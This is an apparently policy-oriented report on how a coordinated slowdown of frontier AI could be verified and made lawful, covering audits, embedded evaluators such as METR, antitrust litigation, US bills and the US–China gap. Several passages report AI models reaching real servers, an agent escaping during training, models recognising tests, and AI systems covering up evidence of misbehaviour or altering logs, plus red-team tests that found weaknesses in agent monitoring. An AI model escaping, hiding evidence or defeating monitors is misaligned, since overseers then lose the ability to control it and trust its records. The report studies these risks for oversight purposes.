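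Engineers could fit some versions of the taps and sensors to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, but in July 2025 many of the devices either did not exist or had never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. They expect that a determined party could get round the devices, including the features inside chips, until research makes substantial progress. Two hostile states that signed a treaty in early 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on people to verify it.

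Auditors can also check a sample of a company's declarations. Every two weeks under Dean and Larsen's plan, an auditor would check about 30 projects that the company had not counted as capabilities research. If the company had mislabelled 5% of these projects, one round would have a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If it had mislabelled 1%, the chance would be 26%, and the auditor would need about ten rounds, or 20 weeks, to reach a 95% chance. Twenty weeks is too long if the one false label hides the company's most important experiment, so auditors should examine all the largest jobs and sample only the rest. They also need an independent count of chip-hours, because a sample cannot include a job that the company left off the list.

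### Asking the people who do the work

A large secret project usually needs many people, and any of them might report it. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% within a year, but only 15% within the first month. If only 20 people know, the chance over the year falls to 18%.

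Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Staff would report privately and only about matters the agreement covers, so they would not have to publish their employer's secrets. They would also need protection from their own government, which might be the party breaking the agreement.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Better lie-detection technology might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that people could abuse it. How well interviews and whistleblowing work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are.

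Many staff seem to care enough about the pace of AI to speak up, since 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know what a project is for. Whistleblowing would then become less reliable just as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement became more important.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" in making a promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

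春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six-member METR team can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis.

Evaluators working on site at a developer can learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether researchers label their projects honestly or have started using a new model too early. They may also hear about a training run before it starts, and could warn other parties before the developer breaches a limit. But they cannot inspect a project they don't know about, and evaluators at Anthropic learn nothing about what OpenAI is doing.

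Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors. They have similar daily access but lack the supervisors' authority. A bank cannot remove its supervisors, and their agency can order it to change its conduct, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The comparison would be much more accurate if Congress required embedded evaluators, as Amodei has asked it to.

### What outside access has found so far

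Several competitors have already let the same organisation examine them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agreement on pace could build on this, since a developer will find it easier to trust an evaluator's checks on a rival if it has already worked with that evaluator.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses that the companies had missed. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks early in 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found a number of new vulnerabilities. If one or two people can do this in three weeks, a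 permanent team could probably find much more.

Anthropic found a fourth case of models reaching real servers only because it was preparing to show its records to METR. The automated search that found the first three had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the omission in August and found the fourth case, which dated from January.

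Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. The company had disclosed the three cases it knew about but had overlooked another for seven months. A developer could likewise exceed a limit on AI research without its managers knowing, so inspectors need to look for honest mistakes as well as cheating.

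The parties also need to protect the records they rely on. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should guard their monitoring tools as critical to security. If a developer's AI agents could alter its logs, the logs might record a slowdown that had not happened, even if everyone at the company was honest.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

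Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two of its eight main claims are that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

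In October, three METR researchers assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reassurance will therefore weaken as models become more capable, unless Anthropic's methods improve.

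Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. This is a good argument for letting evaluators see everything, and for requiring them to say whether an omission makes a company look better than it should.

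Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and details after the company's comments. The reviewers started before Anthropic announced the new access in October and expect different terms in future.

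Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An agreement should require developers to do the same, because an evaluator who can compare the two versions can tell when the public one is misleading.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

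METR wrote in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of AI research there, and it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has also published findings unfavorable to a company, as the October review shows. These facts ease concerns about financial influence, but friendships can still affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask.

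A developer can also influence what the public reads about an evaluation of its model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) evaluated it using ordinary software access and some information from the company. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR recorded its observations on 23 September but did not post the summary on its website until 9 November, 47 days later. If other developers had needed this information during a 60-day wait starting on 23 September, they would have received it near the end.

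An agreement could deal with social ties by having government specialists, or people approved by rival companies, work alongside METR's staff. OpenAI would have more reason to believe a finding about Anthropic if someone it had helped choose had seen the evidence.

Staffing would be harder to fix. Six evaluators at each of six companies would make 36 people, all of whom would need to understand frontier research and be willing to turn down jobs at the companies that pay most for that knowledge. They would also hold secrets from several rivals. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with secrets from every major developer would be a much more attractive target.

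Gyges's point about authority is less serious for an agreement on pace than for general oversight, because the evaluators would only need to see the evidence and tell the other parties, who could then respond. The evaluators would not have to punish anyone themselves. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI agreement could use the same rule. Anthropic could still dismiss METR, but its rivals would then have reason to stop relying on its promise.

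### Do sound tests exist?

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks people have started talking about verification too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass that test.

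Cotra wants investigators to gather much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, and scientists with no stake in moving fast could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators had done a good job. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would not have to accept their judgement on every difficult question.

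Anthropic replies that publishing some of the evidence could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. This does limit what can be published, particularly during a slowdown, when publishing a method for faster research could undo part of the benefit. But companies have an interest in calling evidence sensitive, so an evaluator rather than the company should decide what to withhold.

Cotra's objection is strongest when a developer claims that its model is safe enough to continue. Evaluators can check much more precise claims without first solving alignment, such as a claim that the company used no more than 20% of its computing power for research, or that it kept a new model away from its researchers for 60 days.

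Ending a slowdown would still depend on difficult tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An agreement would need to fund better tests while it was in force, or developers might have no reliable way to show that they could safely speed up again.

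### Which limits could parties check soonest?

A waiting period at the leading American companies would be the easiest limit to check. Anthropic already has evaluators, OpenAI has promised to let them in, and an auditor could record a fingerprint of each new model on the day its wait began. The companies could probably have this working within months. A cap on research compute would take more preparation, because the companies would first have to agree on how to classify their projects. Auditors could start with job logs and samples.

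Governments hostile to each other would need supply records, inspections and intelligence as well as evaluators and logs, because a state could hide a project from its own companies' inspectors. Imperfect checks can work well together. If three independent checks each had a 60% chance of catching a breach, there would be a 94% chance that at least one caught it. That chance would be lower if all three relied on the same company records, because one false record could mislead them all.

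More checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors checked 200 sites a month and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would raise two false alarms every month. The parties would need a quick, private way to resolve these, or they might abandon an agreement that everyone was keeping.

If Anthropic's requirement that nobody could get ahead in secret is taken literally, no set of checks can guarantee it. The harm from a breach depends on how long it lasts, so a more realistic standard would be that inspectors would probably find a hidden project before it gained a decisive lead. By that standard, small secret projects are tolerable for now, but they would become more dangerous as algorithms improved and developers needed fewer chips to reach the frontier.

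IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technology together. This work could begin before either government accepted a limit on its developers. Engineers from both countries could try to defeat the same network taps and sensors, and fix the faults they found before a treaty depended on the equipment.

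## Would competition law and the US government allow a joint slowdown?

The leading American companies could probably agree on a waiting period and have evaluators checking it within months, but their lawyers might tell them not to sign. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may break the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, and could end up in court. A developer can legally slow down alone, and Congress can order every developer to slow down.

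### Why a promise between rivals is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

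A court could apply the rule of reason instead. The Supreme Court did so in 1984 when it examined a limit on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, but the Court still struck the limit down.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be allowed to argue that slowing down makes people safer. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would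 fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's chief lawyer would still have to consider that winning could take years of litigation.

American enforcers have seen companies misuse agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. Slower research made the public less safe in that case. A joint AI slowdown would also be an agreement among rivals to innovate less, although its purpose would be to protect the public.

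Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be safer in court, but no developer could rely on it when deciding whether to slow down.

### What companies can probably do together

Sharing information about hazards is probably lawful. If Anthropic discovered how its models were escaping from a test environment, it could warn OpenAI without either company agreeing to produce less. The companies would risk breaking competition law if they went on to discuss release dates, prices or research plans.

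Common safety standards are also probably lawful if they are no stricter than safety requires and other companies can meet them. But standards can slow companies down too. Requiring outsiders to test a model before release causes delay only because testing takes time, while requiring everyone to wait 60 days, whatever the tests find, is much closer to companies agreeing on how fast to progress.

Felstead examines a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that falls between the two. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once someone has investigated the danger and reduced it to an agreed level. The legal risk depends on how the companies structure the arrangement.

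| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, if rivals continue |
| Share information about hazards | Probably low | None directly |
| Adopt common safety standards | Moderate, depending on the details | A delay while companies meet them |
| Each contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement | Potentially large |
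| Agree with each other to pause or to limit their rate of progress | High | Potentially large |
| Obey a law that requires them to slow | Very low | Whatever the law requires |

The shared auditor is a clever compromise, but Felstead acknowledges that one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. A court could conclude that the separate contracts were really a single agreement.

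### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), their only claim is that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow how fast their models improve, and they ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

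The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their allegation that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis the same day were the acceptance. They also cite Altman's remark two days later that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

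The plaintiffs also allege private coordination. Senior employees of several labs signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July, and the plaintiffs say company representatives have met regularly in a working group since then. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs accuse the companies of taking a "shortcut" by replacing individual accountability with collective restraint (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

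Antitrust plaintiffs usually show that a price went up. These plaintiffs say their subscriptions cost the same but will be worth less, because customers pay partly for a steady supply of improvements. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose 20 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a jury decided the slowdown had made each subscription worth 5% less. The loss would be $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, which the court would triple to $720 million. Those damages would be only about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so an order forbidding the slowdown might matter more.

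The suit has several weaknesses. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product they can buy, because models take months to develop. They argue instead that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. That will be hard to show, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had stronger models on sale by November. OpenAI can also explain its September halt by pointing to the agent that escaped during training.

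It is also unclear what the companies agreed to. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all welcomed Amodei's essay, but none publicly accepted a rate of progress or a length of delay. The companies could argue that they were only debating public policy, and the law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules. The working group may be a greater danger to them, because the plaintiffs can demand records of what its members discussed if the court lets the case proceed.

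By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had answered and the court had not certified a class. Answers were due on 14 and 15 October, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. The plaintiffs may well fail to prove that the companies had made a deal by September. A future plaintiff could prove one much more easily if the companies signed the kind of agreement on pace that Amodei wants.

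The suit may already be affecting how companies talk about slowing down. Amodei's November essay describes Anthropic's new limits as "voluntary and unilateral actions", which is accurate and also the safest description legally.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and in September asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

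They can both be right, because OpenAI can admit evaluators, improve its monitoring and warn rivals about hazards without an exemption. Limiting the industry's rate of progress does require legal protection, and Altman did not say OpenAI would agree to such a limit without it.

Stan reports that the plaintiffs in Buist present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, companies will have less reason to ask publicly whether a safety plan is legal.

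*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies during work on the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before the essay appeared. But when the plaintiffs sued in September, they could still say that Congress had enacted no exemption.

The companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors.

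How much an antitrust exemption would protect the leading AI companies from competition depends on what it allows and who else has to slow. If only the leaders slowed, smaller companies would have time to catch up. But the leaders could also use a joint slowdown to spend less on research while charging the same prices, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. They would gain even more if they persuaded the government to hold newcomers to the same pace.

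Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned whether companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption are sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be compatible, because an exemption could let the companies start slowing down while Congress was still writing a law. Once the law required a slowdown, they would hardly need the exemption, so Ferguson would have reason to doubt a company that wanted to keep it indefinitely.

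Independent experts are also wary. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects the views of a panel of antitrust specialists. Almost none wanted Congress to create a special exemption. Many thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another didn't trust the agencies to weigh safety against competition, because they might then start weighing other political goals too.

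Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one for safety, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Congress could, for example, require a government observer at every meeting, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and have the exemption expire after a year or two. A company that wanted only to slow down safely would lose little by accepting these terms.

### Routes that exist already

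Miller, a lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Miller finds several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

The companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe their plan in advance, and the department would tell them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts favour these options, partly because an agency can withdraw a letter more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The two agencies have also opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead reports that several respondents have asked them to protect joint safety work.

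However, a letter from the Justice Department does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The four subscribers in Buist could have sued even if the department had approved everything the companies did. If Amodei wants a waiver that stops such suits, he needs Congress to pass it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against private suits. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and if the members notify the government, it limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. Rival developers could use it to build better monitoring tools together. It would not help them much with a slowdown, because it generally does not cover agreements that restrict what research the members do outside the venture.

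The companies can therefore begin much of the work a slowdown would need, including shared tests and better ways to detect cheating, but they cannot safely agree on the slowdown itself.

### The White House accord

The US government could remove the legal risk by requiring the slowdown, but it chose self-regulation when President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino reports that the accord's four layers (internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight) cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.

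None of this has legal force or limits how fast anyone may develop AI. A company's internal team or board might delay a model until staff fixed a fault, but no outsider could force it to. The accord says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's reading is more useful to anyone who wants a slowdown, because an auditor hired under the accord could later check compliance with a real limit.

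The president's signature would not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings under the accord to agree on a pace of development. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court said oil companies would have had no immunity even if federal officials had tacitly approved their scheme. The accord makes a federal lawsuit over safety meetings less likely, but subscribers and states could still sue.

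### Could any of the bills compel a slowdown?

The government already has some power over advanced models, but the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic restricted only who could use them. Limiting how quickly Anthropic could build its next model would probably require a new law.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban would go further.

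| Measure | Form | Could it compel a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised bill | Only by blocking individual models; it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Bill | It could delay releases, because advanced models would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Yes; the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
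| Sanders's proposed ban | Proposal | Yes; it would stop the most advanced development |

A regulator could slow development by blocking models, but only after finding that a particular model was dangerous. If the evaluations were slow or inconclusive, development might continue in the meantime.

Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would delay customers' access to new models. It would affect research less if developers could keep using unreleased models internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring. A law meant to slow recursive self-improvement would also have to cover training or internal use, as Amodei's outline for legislation would.

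Sacks objects to any new AI agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicts long queues for model approval and a handicap against China, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The worry about queues is reasonable, because a regulator with too few staff would delay harmless and dangerous models alike, and its budget would determine how long they waited. People who want a slowdown should also want the agency to be well staffed, so that it can tell which models need more time.

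The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three congressional proposals with an explicit power to limit the growth of capabilities. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. A developer that produced a new model every 120 days could finish four in that time. Congress could shorten this gap by letting a simple waiting period take effect first, while the regulator hired staff and developed its tests.

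A ban like the one Sanders wants would be the clearest way to compel a stop, and it would cause no antitrust problem. Legislators would still have to define "the most advanced AI", and training compute alone would be a poor definition. A ban would go well beyond what the developers have offered to accept.

Trump may refuse to sign any of these. He has rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", Fortune reports. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes strong legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But they would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto.

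States could act sooner. None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt the cap on research computing power and the waiting period in SB 27. Companies that slowed because state law required it would have a good defence against an antitrust suit, although SB 27 would face political opposition and legal challenges.

### Who should write the rules?

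Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let AI companies shape their own regulation even if their leaders mean well. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted. Anthropic would have little to change, while its competitors would have to catch up. Critics of big technology companies and opponents of regulation such as Sacks both make this charge of regulatory capture. Hanley and Rao, for example, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

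Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. He argues that the industry would capture them without government oversight and the threat of heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic might earn a fifth as much as the employees nearby and would eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the commission could do much more under existing law to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

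Legislation would address much of this. Congress could have the government choose and pay the evaluators, bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected, and fine companies that withheld records. Amodei wants the government to require embedded evaluators, so he and Karpf disagree less about whether government authority is needed than about how much influence Anthropic should have over how it is used.

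But companies can capture a law, just as they can a voluntary scheme. They can afford more lobbyists than anyone else, and they hold most of the evidence. For instance, Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence about how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so legislators setting a limit might have to take the company's word for what was practical. Congress could reduce this dependence by giving its own experts confidential access to the evidence and by hearing from smaller developers before choosing thresholds.

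Legislators can also look at which companies a rule would burden most. A $10 million audit would cost less than 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but 10% of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A requirement to audit every model would therefore protect Anthropic from small competitors. A cap on research computing power that applied only to the largest developers would burden Anthropic far more than the start-up. Such a cap would not keep small competitors out, though Anthropic could still have other selfish reasons to support it.

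## Would China take part, and could others slow without it?

A law passed in Washington or California would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Amodei therefore argues that companies in democratic countries can slow by no more than their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. The second is that even if they avoided those risks, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

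On this view, the size of the lead determines how long the United States could slow down without China. Estimates range from a few weeks to nine months.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Evaluators usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by giving them the same tests, finding the earliest American model that matched a given Chinese one, and counting the months between their release dates. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, and that other estimates put it at roughly seven.

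Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close most of this gap in July. It trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

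K3 can look almost level with the top American models on some skills, but it was far behind them in cyber tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested K3 on tasks such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

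Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), so anyone can run and modify them. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and published its weights a month later.

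Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These figures are hard to use for planning a slowdown because the lead in months depends on how fast models improve. A 3% gap equals three months if American models improve by 1% a month, but only one month if they improve by 3%.

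| Source of the estimate | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Spring | Its own V4 model | 3 to 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | Overall performance | 6% |
| AISI | July, broadly unchanged in December | Open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| China Daily | October | Overall performance | About 3% |

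The gap may now be widening. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

A reasonable range for the American lead in late 2026 is four to eight months, but this is probably too low because most of the estimates use release dates. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview in the spring, when the public had no access to it. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies can say how much to correct the range.

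Even within this range, the exact length of the lead matters. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by just over four months. That delay would use up about half of an eight-month lead, but it would be slightly longer than a four-month lead. In the four-month case, by his own rule, Amodei could not support even his opening proposal unless China slowed too.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

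Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year. They make six months of progress instead of twelve. If Chinese developers continue as before, the lead falls from nine months to three.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that planners should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into the part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and the part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and help from American models.

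The second part means that a slowdown would shrink the American lead by less, because slower American progress gives Chinese developers less to copy. If 40% of their progress depends on new American models, and that share slows to half speed when American development does, they would make 9.6 months of progress during the year, leaving a lead of 5.4 months. But this effect would take time to appear, because a developer nine months behind still has nine months of existing American work to learn from.

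However, a slowdown could shrink the American lead by giving Chinese companies time to build more chips and train more researchers before American models reached a dangerous level. If this let them work a sixth faster, they would make 14 months of progress in a year, and the lead would fall to one month.

| What happens in China while American companies work at half speed for a year | Chinese progress | Remaining American lead |
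|---|---|---|
| Developers continue as before | 12 months | 3 months |
| 40% of their progress slows along with American models | 9.6 months | 5.4 months |
| They use the extra time to work a sixth faster | 14 months | 1 month |
| The United States blocks all the copying behind that 40% | 7.2 months | 7.8 months |

Nobody has measured the 40%, so the table shows only the direction and rough size of each effect. It still shows why tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation special attention, because distillation may contribute a lot to Chinese capability and American companies can act to limit it.

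It also matters whether Chinese developers have sped up recently too. If American companies have doubled their speed and Chinese companies have not, American companies could return to their old speed and keep their present lead. AISI's results suggest that Chinese developers have also sped up, since the cyber gap would otherwise have grown. But its latest comparison uses an American model from June, and Amodei dates the drastic acceleration to about the summer, so the comparison may be too early to show the effect.

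*America First* considers the United States the only country able to produce a frontier model, so it asks whether the United States could pace AI development alone. It points out that global coordination is necessary only if China would otherwise overtake the United States. This is a good argument for trying a slowdown of a few months before China has agreed to anything. It is a much weaker argument for a slowdown of several years, which would give China time to replace most of what it now gets from the United States.

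### Is the lead worth protecting?

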